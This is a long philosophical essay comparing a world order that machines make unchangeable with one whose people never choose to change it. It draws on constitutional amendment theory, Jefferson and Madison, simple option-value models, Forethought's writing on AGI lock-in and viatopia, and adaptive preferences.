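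Ross's solution, as Suber's *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* describes it, is an invisible amendment clause that nobody can change, which stands above the written clause and authorises its replacement. One obvious reply is to put dates on the clauses. The three-quarters rule applies until the regions adopt another, and the two-thirds rule applies afterwards, so the two never hold at the same time. Suber lists several published answers to Ross, including papers by Joseph Raz and Norbert Hoerster in 1972 and John Finnis in 1973. His own book draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's theory that a rule is law because people accept it as law, so a new clause needs acceptance rather than a proof from the old clause.

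If Ross is right, even the most open charter rests on one rule that cannot be changed. This would not be very alarming, because the rule would only pass authority from one amendment clause to the next. If acceptance is what counts, Article 79(3) lasts only as long as Germans and their officials keep treating it as law. Permanence in any human legal order would then be partly a choice, whatever is written in its text. In Case A the officials are machines, and their acceptance is what matters.

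Suber distinguishes two kinds of amending power, a distinction useful to someone drafting a charter. A "self-embracing" power can permanently amend, limit or abolish itself. A "continuing" power can do anything except destroy itself. Suber connects the second kind to John Stuart Mill's remark that being allowed to give away one's freedom is not freedom.

Case B, as described so far, has a self-embracing power because its people can vote to end voting, which could turn it into Case A. A continuing power would prevent this, but only through an unamendable rule that takes away the option of ending voting. So no amendment procedure keeps every option open forever. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes what amounts to a continuing power that machines protect. Its list of endorsed channels would have to be unamendable, as the protection of human dignity is in Germany's constitution, so the founders would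 be choosing that list for everyone after them.

### What national constitutions can show

The best evidence on how long charters last comes from states. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), the political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton calculated that the average constitution has lasted about 19 years. Albert reports in The Sun that the average in democracies is 43 years. The 19-year figure is a worldwide average across history and includes constitutions that lasted only a month.

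If constitutions had the same chance of ending every year, an average lifespan of 19 years would mean a chance of about 5% a year, and about one in 200 would reach 100 years. With an average of 43 years, the chance would be about 2.3% a year, and about one in ten would reach 100 years. The US Constitution, in force for more than two centuries, is therefore rare. Both rates are more than 30,000 times the rate that would give an even chance of lasting a million years. But they apply to texts rather than political orders. A country can replace its constitution and keep most of its institutions, or keep the text while the government ignores it.

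Averages cannot show whether a charter lasts longer if it is easy to amend, but the American founders could argue about this from experience. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first charter, amendments needed approval from Congress and all thirteen states. Some won the approval of eleven or twelve states, but none passed. At the convention of 1787, according to GPO's commentary, George Mason argued that it was better to provide a regular way to amend the new charter than to leave change "to chance and violence". The history of the Articles supports him, since the states replaced a charter they could not amend.

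Amendment procedures may matter less than Mason supposed. Ginsburg and Melton's *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) found that a country's "amendment culture" predicts how often it changes its constitution better than the difficulty of its formal amendment rule does. Amendment culture is the shared attitude to whether amending a constitution is desirable, apart from the merits of any particular amendment. If this is right, a world order could have an amendment procedure that is easy to use but that nobody uses, because people have come to think the charter should not be changed.

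But the result depends on how the two researchers measured culture. They used the rate of amendment under the country's previous constitution rather than asking people about their attitudes, as *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, an article in the California Law Review, explains. On this measure, American culture appears completely resistant to amendment because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation. Yet the Articles required unanimity, and up to twelve of the thirteen states had been willing to change them. In this case, an effect of the amendment rule was counted as culture. The same could happen wherever a country carries its old amendment rule over into a new constitution. So the study is good evidence that formal difficulty predicts amendment rates less well than people assume, but weaker evidence that attitudes explain the rest.

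A larger problem with applying this evidence to a world order is that national constitutions exist among other states, and many of them ended for that reason. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years and ended in military defeat. Outsiders can also bring change without invading. Japan had almost given up guns before an American fleet arrived in 1853, and then rearmed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world order would have no foreign fleets or richer neighbours, so the 19-year average for national constitutions probably greatly understates how long its charter would last.

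The amendment procedure also matters more in a world order because there are no rival states. A state whose procedure fails may still change through defeat in war, imitation of other countries or revolution with help from abroad, but the people of a world order would have only the procedure and whatever resistance the enforcers could not suppress. A country can tolerate a clause as rigid as Article V of the US Constitution partly because it has these other routes to change, or at least can cite other countries as examples when arguing for change. Evidence from states is therefore a better guide to how amendment procedures fail than to how long a world order would last.

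Medicine might eventually end ageing, and generational turnover might then disappear as a source of change too. Nearly the same people could vote on a charter every 25 years. It is uncertain how much this would matter. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future. The analysis found that without ageing, the average dictator would hold power for only four more years. This suggests that dictators seldom lose power through old age, but they are a poor guide to voters because voters aren't overthrown.

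### Charters that expire

Founders can give a charter an end date instead of an amendment procedure. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes so powerful that it turns into a world government, whether or not anyone planned this. They argue that a coalition of democratic countries should run such a project under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. Their reason is that designing a good world government is very hard, and people would do it better after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. They describe the note as unfinished work and hold its conclusions weakly.

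Another of MacAskill and Hadshar's proposals, that each country's share of the votes stay fixed, shows why an end date would help. If votes followed population, a country could seize power by multiplying its citizens, whether biological or digital. But fixed shares gradually become unfair. Suppose two countries start with equal populations and equal shares, and one grows by 3% a year while the other stays the same size. After a century, the growing country has about 19 times as many people, and each of them has about a nineteenth of the voting power of a citizen of the other country. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this tension and see it as another reason to keep the first arrangements temporary.

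Their precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation for communications satellites, whose members first signed a temporary agreement and committed to renegotiating it. Intelsat shows that governments will sign such a commitment and that it can lead to a later settlement. It is weaker evidence about a world government. Intelsat's members kept their armies, their other treaties and their ability to build satellites elsewhere, so each had something to bargain with in the renegotiation. A project that had disarmed every rival by its tenth year could ignore the agreement, and nobody outside could enforce it.

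MacAskill and Hadshar hope that the members would restrain one another. In a simplified model, they put the chance that a democratic country's leader has authoritarian impulses at 20%. If the project could become an autocracy only with all four governments complicit, the chance would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. As with the stored copies of a constitution, this holds only if the failures are independent. Ebenezer Dukakis, commenting on the note, warns that citizens often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their compatriots, so national politics could merge into one global contest with a single point of failure. If there were a 5% chance that one political movement would capture all four governments, the risk would be at least 5%, about thirty times the first estimate.

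MacAskill had proposed something more gradual a few months earlier in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*. He imagines that the country leading in AI invites every country to a constitutional convention, which has one month to settle questions such as who owns the resources of space and what rights AIs have. If the delegates decided that a month was too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again. They could repeat this for as long as they needed, and they would know more each time. A one-month commitment is also far easier to obtain than a promise to deliberate for centuries.

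One reader, Jacob Watts, replied that a world whose constitutions each last longer than the one before is sliding into lock-in, first for a month, then for a year, and so on. He also questioned the comparison with lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers use each secure period to gain a longer one. Those rulers want the same thing throughout, but people who are deliberating may change their aims, so it is less clear why their constitutions should keep lasting longer.

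A calculation supports Watts's worry about length. Suppose a charter's first term lasts a year and each renewal doubles the term. Twenty terms would cover just over a million years, with only nineteen renewals. If there were a 1% chance at each renewal that people would choose something else, the charter would have about an 83% chance of surviving all nineteen. With a vote every 25 years and the same 1% chance, it would have about a 2% chance of lasting ten thousand years. People under the doubling charter would never have voted to make it permanent and would never have lost the right to review it. But its last term would run for 524,288 years, and almost everyone who ever lived under it would be born after one renewal and die before the next, so for them it would be a Case A charter.

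This objection applies to lengthening terms, not to renewal itself. A convention could set a limit that no later term may exceed, such as 25 years, or let a majority call an early review at any time. The limit would then be another rule that someone has to protect against amendment. MacAskill's proposal is strongest for the first few decades, when delegates would be learning quickly and a year's delay would do little harm, and weakest once people feel sure enough of their answers to stop questioning them.

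### Reading a procedure

Whether a charter is open to change depends on details that its amendment article may not mention, such as who can propose an amendment. The draft discussed at the American convention in September 1787 relied on the states to start the process. Alexander Hamilton wanted Congress to be able to act because it would notice problems first, while George Mason feared that Congress would block amendments the states favoured. The delegates provided for both routes, but the states have never obtained a convention, and Congress has proposed every amendment. If only a governing council could propose changes to a world charter, ten billion people who agreed on a change would have no way to start the process.

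An order's openness to change depends more on the size of the smallest group that can block a change than on the size of the majority in favour. It takes 13 states to block an amendment under Article V, whereas one state was enough under the Articles of Confederation. A group that can stop a change under one procedure may be unable to stop it under another, as California's experience shows, so blocking power should be assessed for every available procedure.

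Those who interpret the rules can also limit what may be amended. The Indian constitution gives the legislature full power of amendment, but the Supreme Court has ruled that this power does not extend to the constitution's "basic structure", which includes federalism and secularism. Albert also describes a case in which Canada's Supreme Court protected its own essential features from ordinary amendment. Courts can reverse such rulings, and their judges change over time. In a world order, however, the interpreters might be machines with permanent goals, and an unamendable rule that they read into the charter could last as long as one the founders wrote.

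People must also be able to learn what others think and what else is possible. If sixty voters in a hundred want a change but each believes that only ten do, they have little reason to call a vote, even if 51 votes would be enough. Whoever runs the polls, the archives and the news can maintain that belief without changing the amendment procedure. People in a state can check such beliefs against foreign newspapers and the example of other countries. A world order would need substitutes for these, such as provinces that govern themselves differently and publish the results, or bodies independent of the government that have the right to count votes and conduct surveys.

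Finally, a charter should state what happens if nobody acts. Suppose that 45 voters in a hundred want to keep a charter, 40 want to end it and 15 don't vote. The same opinions would keep the charter if ending it took 51 votes, but end it if renewing it took 51. If the charter lapsed with nothing to replace it, power might pass to whoever controlled the enforcing machines, and frightened voters would renew almost anything to prevent that. They would be freer to refuse if the charter named a modest fallback, such as a caretaker government with limited powers and a date for the next convention.

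## Is it worse to enter an order that cannot change than one that will not?

Amendment procedures, end dates and fallback governments are valuable because an order's founders might be wrong. If the founders knew for certain that their charter was right, these provisions would only give later people ways to make things worse. The comparison between an order that cannot change and one that will not therefore depends on how likely a mistake is and what would happen afterwards.

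### Mistakes with nobody outside to correct them

Founders have reason to expect mistakes. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) notes that writers since Plato have confidently described ideal societies, many of which now look like dystopias. He expects any utopia designed today to look just as bad to later generations.

The history of utopias shows that later people will disagree with the founders, but unless later judgement tends to be better, it doesn't show that the founders were wrong. People whose values had merely drifted would also see their ancestors as obviously wrong, and they might be the ones who were mistaken.

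Mistakes also do more harm in a singleton, because it has no outside rivals to correct it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself to reduce this danger. That would work better in Case B than in Case A. In Case A, provinces could try different schools and taxes, but none could ever test alternatives to the rules the charter fixes. The people of Case B could exempt a province from part of the charter for fifty years and see how it got on.

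### Binding people who never agreed

People born under even an excellent charter can complain that nobody asked them. The classic statement of this complaint is *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789. Jefferson started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy its produce without owning it. He argued that if one generation could leave unlimited debts to the next, it could consume the produce of several generations to come, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. He imagined that Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled the entire rental income of France. The living French, he argued, would not have to hand their country over to the Genoese, because generations relate to each other as independent nations do.

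Jefferson then calculated how long a generation could bind itself. Using a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon and assuming a stable population, he found that half of the people over 21 at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires after that. To enforce one for longer, he wrote, "is an act of force, and not of right".

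Case A breaks this rule as soon as its twentieth year begins. In Case B, each generation can repeal what it inherited, but Jefferson thought the power of repeal would be as good as an end date only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. Under real governments, he argued, the people cannot assemble, their representation is unequal, factions take over the public councils, and bribery corrupts them. Case B comes close to his standard only because its votes are honest and anyone may campaign. Each obstacle to repeal by a majority would make Case B more like Case A.

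The 19-year figure depends on how long people live. If nobody aged, and each person had a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in any year, half of the founding adults would still be alive after nearly 1,400 years, and Jefferson's method would let them bind the world for that long. But in a growing population, people who had never voted on the charter would become the majority much sooner, so a term based only on the founders' deaths would be too long.

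In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison raises three practical objections to constitutions that expire. A government so often revised would lose the respect that age gives it, regular revision would create factions that might not otherwise exist, and a lapse might leave the country with no government. If ordinary laws expired too, most property rights would end with them. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people who wanted to restore the old rights would struggle violently with those who wanted new ones.

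Madison also thought that the living owe something to the dead. They inherit improvements as well as burdens, and a debt taken on to repel an invader benefits people not yet born. On his view, fairness requires only that the dead not burden the living with more than they gave them. A charter that ended war might pass this test easily. But Madison was thinking mainly of debts, which a later generation can pay off, whereas people under a charter without an amendment procedure can never discharge their obligation.

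Madison's deepest argument is that if people were bound only by rules they had expressly accepted, majority rule would not bind anyone who came of age under it, because it rests on an earlier agreement. Every law would need unanimous approval again whenever new members joined. Madison therefore inferred tacit assent wherever no positive dissent appears. This is a good reply to Jefferson, and it applies to Case B as well, since nobody alive in its four-hundredth generation chose to settle things by voting. However, silence is evidence of assent only if speaking up could have made a difference. People in Case B who never call for repeal have passed up a real opportunity, whereas people in Case A may be silent because earlier revolts failed. Madison's defence of inherited constitutions therefore works much better for orders that people could change than for orders they couldn't.

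### What the option to change is worth

Option value is the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) worked out the idea for irreversible environmental decisions. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

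Anthony Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) later set out the basic model. Planners can develop a piece of land now, or leave it and decide in a second period. They cannot undo development. They do not yet know what the land will be worth in the second period, but they will know by the time it begins.

Some invented numbers show what difference this makes. In the second period, a road through a forest will be worth 60, while the forest will be worth either 100 or 10, with equal chances. The average value of the forest is 55, so planners who use averages will build the road now. If they wait, they can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 100 and build the road if it turns out to be worth 10:

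option value = (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60) − 60 = 20

Building at once makes sense only if using the road in the first period is worth at least 20 more than using the forest in that period. The option value is never negative, because planners who learn more can still do what they would have done anyway. Fisher remarks that using averages may seem irrational, but generations of cost-benefit analysts, including him, have done it.

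The same method applies to a world order. Suppose an order is worth 100 if its values are right, which has a probability of 0.7, and 20 if they are wrong and never corrected. If they are wrong and people later correct them, it is worth 90, because some value is lost in the years before the correction.

locked: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76

open and always corrected: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 = 97

The option to change is therefore worth 21. But Fisher points out that an option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker is assumed to learn something by waiting, and that this information has value only because they can still act on it. In Case A, universities might discover what was wrong with the charter, but nobody could use the discovery. If the people in Case B had stopped asking questions, they could change the charter but would never find a reason to. Both orders would then be worth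 76. Openness adds nothing to the expected value if the people never use the option, whatever they learn.

People might also use the option badly. Suppose they have some chance of spoiling a good order, which would reduce its worth from 100 to 20. Then:

value of an open order = 76 + 21 × chance of correcting − 56 × chance of spoiling

The 21 is the probability that the order is wrong (0.3) times the gain from correcting it (70), and the 56 is the probability that it is right (0.7) times the loss from spoiling it (80). The open order is better than the locked one only if the chance of spoiling a right order is less than 0.375 times the chance of correcting a wrong one (21 ÷ 56), so people must be much more likely to change the order when it is wrong. If they would correct a wrong order half the time and spoil a right one a tenth of the time, the open order is worth 80.9. If they would spoil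 a right one a fifth of the time, it is worth 75.3, slightly less than the locked order. If the order were certain to change whether it was right or wrong, it would be worth only 41.

People tend to avoid irreversible decisions when they expect to learn more, which economists call the "irreversibility effect". *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less at one time in return for more at another. A founding generation exhausted by war might similarly prefer a permanent peace now, on flawed terms, to years of insecurity while it looked for better ones.

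### Power that nobody uses

On these figures, a power that people will never use is worth nothing. The republican tradition in political philosophy disagrees. It holds that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because he could give one at any moment. On this view, called freedom as non-domination, people are free when nobody holds unchecked power over them.

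Case C, with a ruler who could change anything but never will, fails this test most plainly. Case A is harder to judge because the founders are dead and the machines have no discretion, so the people have no living master. But republicans usually ask whether people control the power they are subject to, and in Case A they control nothing. The people in Case B do control that power, at least collectively.

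To see whether the unused power matters in itself, we have to remove its effects. Two peoples could live under the same charter for the same million years and agree with it throughout, though only one of them could repeal it. Similarly, a woman's father might have a legal veto over her marriage that he is certain never to use. She will marry whomever she likes, yet many people would say she has a legitimate complaint. The people who cannot repeal their charter could make a similar complaint, since the same rules would govern them whether they agreed or not.

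The difficulty with this view is that unused power is everywhere. A dozen neighbours could overpower any one of us if they joined forces, and the police don't remove the danger, since they could join in. If that counts as domination, everyone is always dominated, and the concept of domination cannot help us choose between world orders. If a republican replies that the neighbours are very unlikely to conspire, then domination depends on how likely people are to use their power, and the ruler in Case C, who is certain never to use hers, doesn't dominate anyone either.

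Perhaps the father's veto is wrong because it is unequal, giving him a power over his daughter that she lacks over him. Inequality explains the three cases better than the mere existence of power does. Voters in Case B have equal power over one another, and the subjects in Case C are plainly beneath their ruler. In Case A, no living person ranks above any other, so its people have less to complain of than the subjects in Case C, though the founders had a say that nobody after them will have.

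The unused vote therefore seems to have some value of its own, though probably not much. It would be hard to defend entering an order worth 60 instead of one worth 76 to get a vote that nobody would ever use. If both orders were worth 76, the vote would be a good reason to choose the one that had it.

The republican argument also applies to the voters. The majority in Case B could abolish voting, which would leave everyone born later without a say. If mere power over others is a wrong, each generation in Case B wrongs all the later ones, even if it never abolishes voting. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore want at least that change to be impossible.

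### Reasons to rule change out

People sometimes do better by removing their own options. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can listen to the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. He knows his judgement will fail while he listens and recover afterwards. Similarly, a people might protect free speech in their charter because they expect that in a panic they would want to silence critics.

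The example of Odysseus supports a delay, such as a second vote two years later, better than a permanent ban, because he needs the rope only until the ship has passed the Sirens, and panics pass too. He also binds himself, whereas founders mostly bind other people, whose judgement may be better than theirs.

A stronger reason for binding is that rivals may be unable to trust each other's promises. For example, two equally strong powers might evenly split a world worth 100. A war would destroy 20 and give the remaining 80 to the winner, so each could expect 40 from fighting now, less than the 50 it has in peace. But one of them is growing, and in ten years it would win a war nine times out of ten. The weaker power could then expect only 8 from fighting, so the stronger could demand nearly everything. The weaker power foresees this and attacks today, although both would prefer to keep the equal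 split. The growing power may sincerely promise never to use its advantage, and its rulers may even keep their word, but the promise won't prevent the war if the weaker power cannot rely on it.

In this example, an order that cannot change is worth more than one that will not. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that rivals jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise. Forethought says such a treaty would need a way for both countries to verify that all the military and law-enforcement machines on each side will obey it. It also says some such treaties would probably be good for both parties and need not last indefinitely. In the example, though, if the growing power were still ahead when a thirty-year treaty expired, the treaty would only have postponed the crisis. An end date, which helps people who are still making up their minds, can therefore hurt people who need a guarantee.

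Some changes need to happen only once to do irreparable damage. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of using weapons powerful enough to collapse civilisation, which many groups would agree should never happen even once. If people voted on a ban every 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of lifting it each time, there would be about a 33% chance of at least one lapse in a million years. For most laws, that risk is tolerable. If people repeal a good tax law by mistake, they can restore it at the next vote, having lost 25 years out of a million, but after a lapse in the weapons ban there might be nobody left to restore it.

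*AGI and Lock-in* extends the argument to values. If a group could lock in its values globally, it might be important to prevent bad and inflexible values from being locked in. The model of correcting and spoiling can be extended to show why. Suppose people vote on their charter every 25 years. If the charter is right, there is a 1% chance at each vote that they will replace it with a wrong one. If it is wrong, there is a 10% chance that they will correct it and a 1% chance that they will abolish voting, which would make the wrong charter permanent. The order is worth 100 while its charter is right and 20 while it is wrong, and the founders' charter has a 70% chance of being right.

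| What the machines protect | What happens | Average worth over a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | After roughly 30,000 years on average, the people abolish voting under a wrong charter | About 22 |
| The whole charter | The founders' charter stays in force, right or wrong | 76 |
| Only the vote | The charter changes from time to time and is right about 91% of the time | About 93 |

Protecting nothing is by far the worst choice. Protecting only the vote does best with these numbers, but not with some others. If people spoiled a right charter in 5% of votes, the charter would be right only two-thirds of the time, and the order would be worth about 73, slightly less than an order that protected the whole charter.

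MacAskill calls this general problem the "lock-in paradox". In a passage of his book quoted in Hanson's 2022 review on Overcoming Bias, he writes that we need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He thinks a hands-off approach would leave the future to cultural evolution, in which the ideologies with the most military power would suppress the rest. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes another passage, in which he recommends steering any lock-in towards open-minded and morally exploratory values, but adds that removing the risk altogether would be even better. The two passages are consistent if removing the risk itself requires a few fixed rules. In the table, only the people who cannot abolish the vote face no risk of a permanent wrong charter.

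Jefferson's proposal runs into the same paradox. He suggested that the French declare in their new constitution that no debt could bind them for more than 19 years. By his own principle, that clause would expire after 19 years, and the next generation could then borrow without limit. Although Madison objected to the proposal, he wrote that he would like to see the principle announced in the United States and "always kept in their view", as a restraint on what the living could impose on their successors.

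The table leaves out the danger that Hanson sees in strong central powers. If the wrong people gained control of machines able to protect the vote against everyone, they could use them to protect something else. Suppose this happened at the start and produced an order worth 20. Protecting only the vote would still be better than protecting the whole charter if the chance of capture were below about 23%. This calculation assumes that machines guarding a whole charter could not be captured. In fact they could be, so protecting only the vote is somewhat better than the calculation suggests. But a 23% chance of capture is not absurdly high for a new world government.

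### Holding the world steady while people think

Founders who don't know what to make permanent might try to fix only the conditions in which people decide. The best-known proposal is the "long reflection". In Ord's *The Precipice*, humanity would first reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to a low level and keep it there, then reflect on what it really wants, and only afterwards set out to achieve its potential. The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, as quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), suggests that the reflection could take tens of thousands of years. MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million.

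Ord accepts change, but he wants people to be confident of their broad aims before each bold and potentially irreversible step, such as redesigning human biology. He also distrusts a world state, because it could permanently lock in bad values. He guesses that the world needs just enough binding international rules to prevent people in one or two countries from endangering everyone's future.

In a 2021 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson called the long reflection "a spectacularly bad idea". His main objection is that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices about work, family or technology push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would require something like a world government. He quotes Felix Stocker, who fears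 that such a period would require authoritarian institutions and doubts that people can solve moral philosophy in a vacuum.

Hanson also doubts that the reflection would end. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could refuse, and the reflection might continue forever. Suppose 20 blocs all had to agree, and each had a 90% chance of agreeing at any review. All 20 would agree only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). If the blocs decided afresh each time, the reflection might last a while but would eventually end. It would never end if one bloc had come to love the reflection for its own sake and always refused. A majority rule would remove that veto but would make it easier to stop too soon.

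The objection about ordinary change is strong against a general halt but weaker against a few specific prohibitions, and Ord's description leans towards the latter. Hanson allows that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, so that people could think longer about especially important actions. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes roughly similar limits. It recommends delaying large claims on the resources of space, perhaps with restrictions that begin once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. It also recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, either after a set time, such as 20 years, or after computers have done a certain amount of work. Measuring by computation would matter in a society of digital minds, because if they thought a thousand times faster than we do, 20 calendar years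 under a law would be equivalent to 20,000 years for them.

The order of Ord's phases raises another problem. The EA Forum's reference entry *Long reflection* reports the objection that people may be unable to secure the world without first making the decisions they were supposed to leave to the reflection. It notes that reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open inevitably conflict, so it may be a mistake to treat one as a stage before the other. The weapons ban is an example, because a world able to enforce it for ever has already settled much about who holds power.

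MacAskill's more recent idea is "viatopia", an intermediate state in which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He treats the long reflection as one possible form of it. Like a good education for a teenager who has no idea what to do in life, a viatopia would provide things that are useful for almost any aim, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep a wide variety of futures possible, help people reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. MacAskill adds that it need not last long, because superintelligent AI could do a great deal of thinking in a short time. This answers part of Hanson's objection, since a decade of restraint would be much easier to enforce than ten thousand years of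 it.

MacAskill's formal definition is looser than his description. It counts any society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. If the 100 in the worked example stands for that outcome, the locked order, worth 76, qualifies, even though it stakes everything on one charter that can never be corrected. The features he lists would rule that order out, so the preference for openness comes from them rather than from the definition.

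Some readers doubted that anybody could build such a society. Commenting on MacAskill, Wei Dai points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and suggests that most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He thinks building such a society would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough for everyone to accept. In terms of the earlier sums, Dai doubts that deliberation makes people much more likely to correct a wrong order than to spoil a right one. If he is right, a society that debated for ten thousand years could end up worth less than one that locked in its first guess.

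Another commenter, David Mathers, asks why people who cannot describe a utopia should be better at describing a viatopia. MacAskill's example of the teenager suggests an answer for things like health and knowledge, which are useful for almost any plan. That answer works less well for rules about how to debate or share power, because people with different ideals want different rules.

### Which facts should decide

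The choice depends heavily on the founders' confidence. If their charter has an even chance of being right, the locked order is worth 60, and openness is better as long as the chance of spoiling a right charter is less than 0.875 times the chance of correcting a wrong one. If they are 90% likely to be right, that multiplier falls to about 0.1, and at 99% it is below 0.01. Near certainty would justify locking almost everything. But people who feel certain are often wrong, and founders who felt 99% sure but were right only 70% of the time would lose most of the value of later correction.

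How well a people corrects its mistakes is easier to observe than whether its founders were right. The evidence includes whether the people have reversed bad laws before, whether opponents can publish, and whether the majority tends to repeal good protections in a crisis. A people with a good record should keep wide powers of amendment, but one that regularly turned on its minorities would have a better case for entrenching minority rights.

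The damage a single mistake can do matters as much as how often people make mistakes. A rule deserves permanent protection if one lapse could end civilisation, start a war that both sides would rather avoid, or abolish the means of correction. But most of a charter, including its economic system and division of offices, covers matters where a bad decision can be corrected a generation later. Founders can therefore fix some rules permanently and leave the rest open to change, though someone offered a finished charter may have to accept or reject it as a whole.

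Neither of the two orders described at the outset leaves such room for choice. Both have a 0.5% chance of deliberate change in a million years, so even if every change were a correction, the option would be worth at most about 0.1 (0.005 × 21) in either. But the first order faces regular revolts and the second almost none, which is evidence about whether each charter is right. Before hearing this, someone might give each charter a 70% chance of being right. Suppose that 80% of wrong charters would provoke regular revolts, against 10% of right ones. The revolts should then lower the first charter's chance of being right to about 23%, and the calm should raise the second's to about 91%. On the earlier scale, the first order is worth about 38 and the second about 93.

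People would also die in the revolts, and there might be five thousand of them. For both reasons it is much worse to enter the order that defeats every attempt than the one whose people never try, although the two are equally likely to change. But the calm is good evidence that the charter is right only if people would have objected to a wrong one. If the founders had designed them to be content, they would be just as calm under a terrible charter.

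## Does a choice to stay count if people were made to want it?

Founders who could design people would have little need to persuade them. MacAskill expects most new beings after AGI to be AIs, whose makers will choose what they want, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose the wants of their biological children too. He considers it much more likely that a dictator who could choose people's wants would have subjects who endorsed the regime, because their designers had made them that way. According to the Forethought essay, people often imagine a dictatorship like the one in *The Handmaid's Tale*, where much of the population secretly dislikes the regime. A ruler who knew nobody would ever rebel would not need to watch or control anyone.

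Such a ruler could even give the subjects of Case C an honest vote on the charter, let anyone campaign for repeal, and lose nothing. Their order would then fit the description of Case B exactly. Everyone could leave it, but nobody would want to, because the order had made them want to stay.

The same could happen without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and people with better views replace them. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress also depends on newcomers whose makers have not shaped their views too heavily. Parents who only wanted good children could design them to share their own morals, and each generation would then pass on its mistakes intact.

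### Fixing one's own mind

People might also do this to themselves. One of Forethought's examples is a political extremist who makes his loyalty to a party irrevocable to prove how deep it is. MacAskill does not expect this to be limited to extremists. Communities might, for instance, press their members to adopt an unshakeable abhorrence of views they consider racist or communist. Once most members had done so, anyone who kept an open mind might look suspicious.

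In Case B, this could prevent even people who had kept their minds open from changing the order. If repeal takes 51 votes out of 100, and fifty voters have permanently fixed their loyalty to the charter, the other fifty could all come to detest it and still lose. If repeal takes 67 votes, 34 fixed voters are enough to prevent it. The votes would still be honest, but people whose minds could change would find the charter as hard to repeal as Case A's.

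Long lives would make this kind of decision stranger. Someone who fixed her loyalty at thirty and lived for ten thousand years would be bound by that choice for 99.7% of her life. Jefferson objected to the dead binding the living, but in this case a young woman would bind her much older self, who would know far more than she did.

### The fox and the grapes

Political philosophers have studied a milder version of this problem. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls wants like his "adaptive preferences", because people form them by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Elster was criticizing the kind of utilitarianism that judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. Such a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only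 because he is convinced he can't have them. Elster asked why wants should settle what is just if they come from "a process that preempts the choice".

The preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* contrasts the fox, whose wants change through a drive he is unaware of, with a Buddhist, who might deliberately work at wanting less. The preface adds that if wants could adapt without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so aiming to satisfy people would give no guidance about which to choose.

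Designers who could fit people to any charter would reach that limit. People would be content under any charter, however cruel, and an opinion poll would measure only how well the designers had succeeded. Calm would then be no evidence that the charter was right, and the order whose people never try to change it would be worth 76 instead of about 93.

People who choose among bad options can seem to have adapted their wants to those options when they haven't. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Serene Khader's 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* treats oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably among the few options they have. Khader opposes liberal feminists such as Martha Nussbaum and Susan Okin, who in her view portray women as victims of backward cultures. Similarly, a citizen who votes to keep a bad charter because repeal would bring chaos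 may have ordinary wants. She prefers the charter to chaos, but she may not approve of having no third option.

### One opinion, ten billion votes

Suppose a founder wants her charter to last forever. She could build machines that defeat every attempt to repeal it, or design voters who will never want to repeal it. Either way, she decides the charter's future before anyone who will live under it is born, and nobody's later judgement can change it. Even if ten billion of these voters choose to keep the charter, their votes only repeat her opinion. On this argument, their choice to stay counts for no more than being unable to leave.

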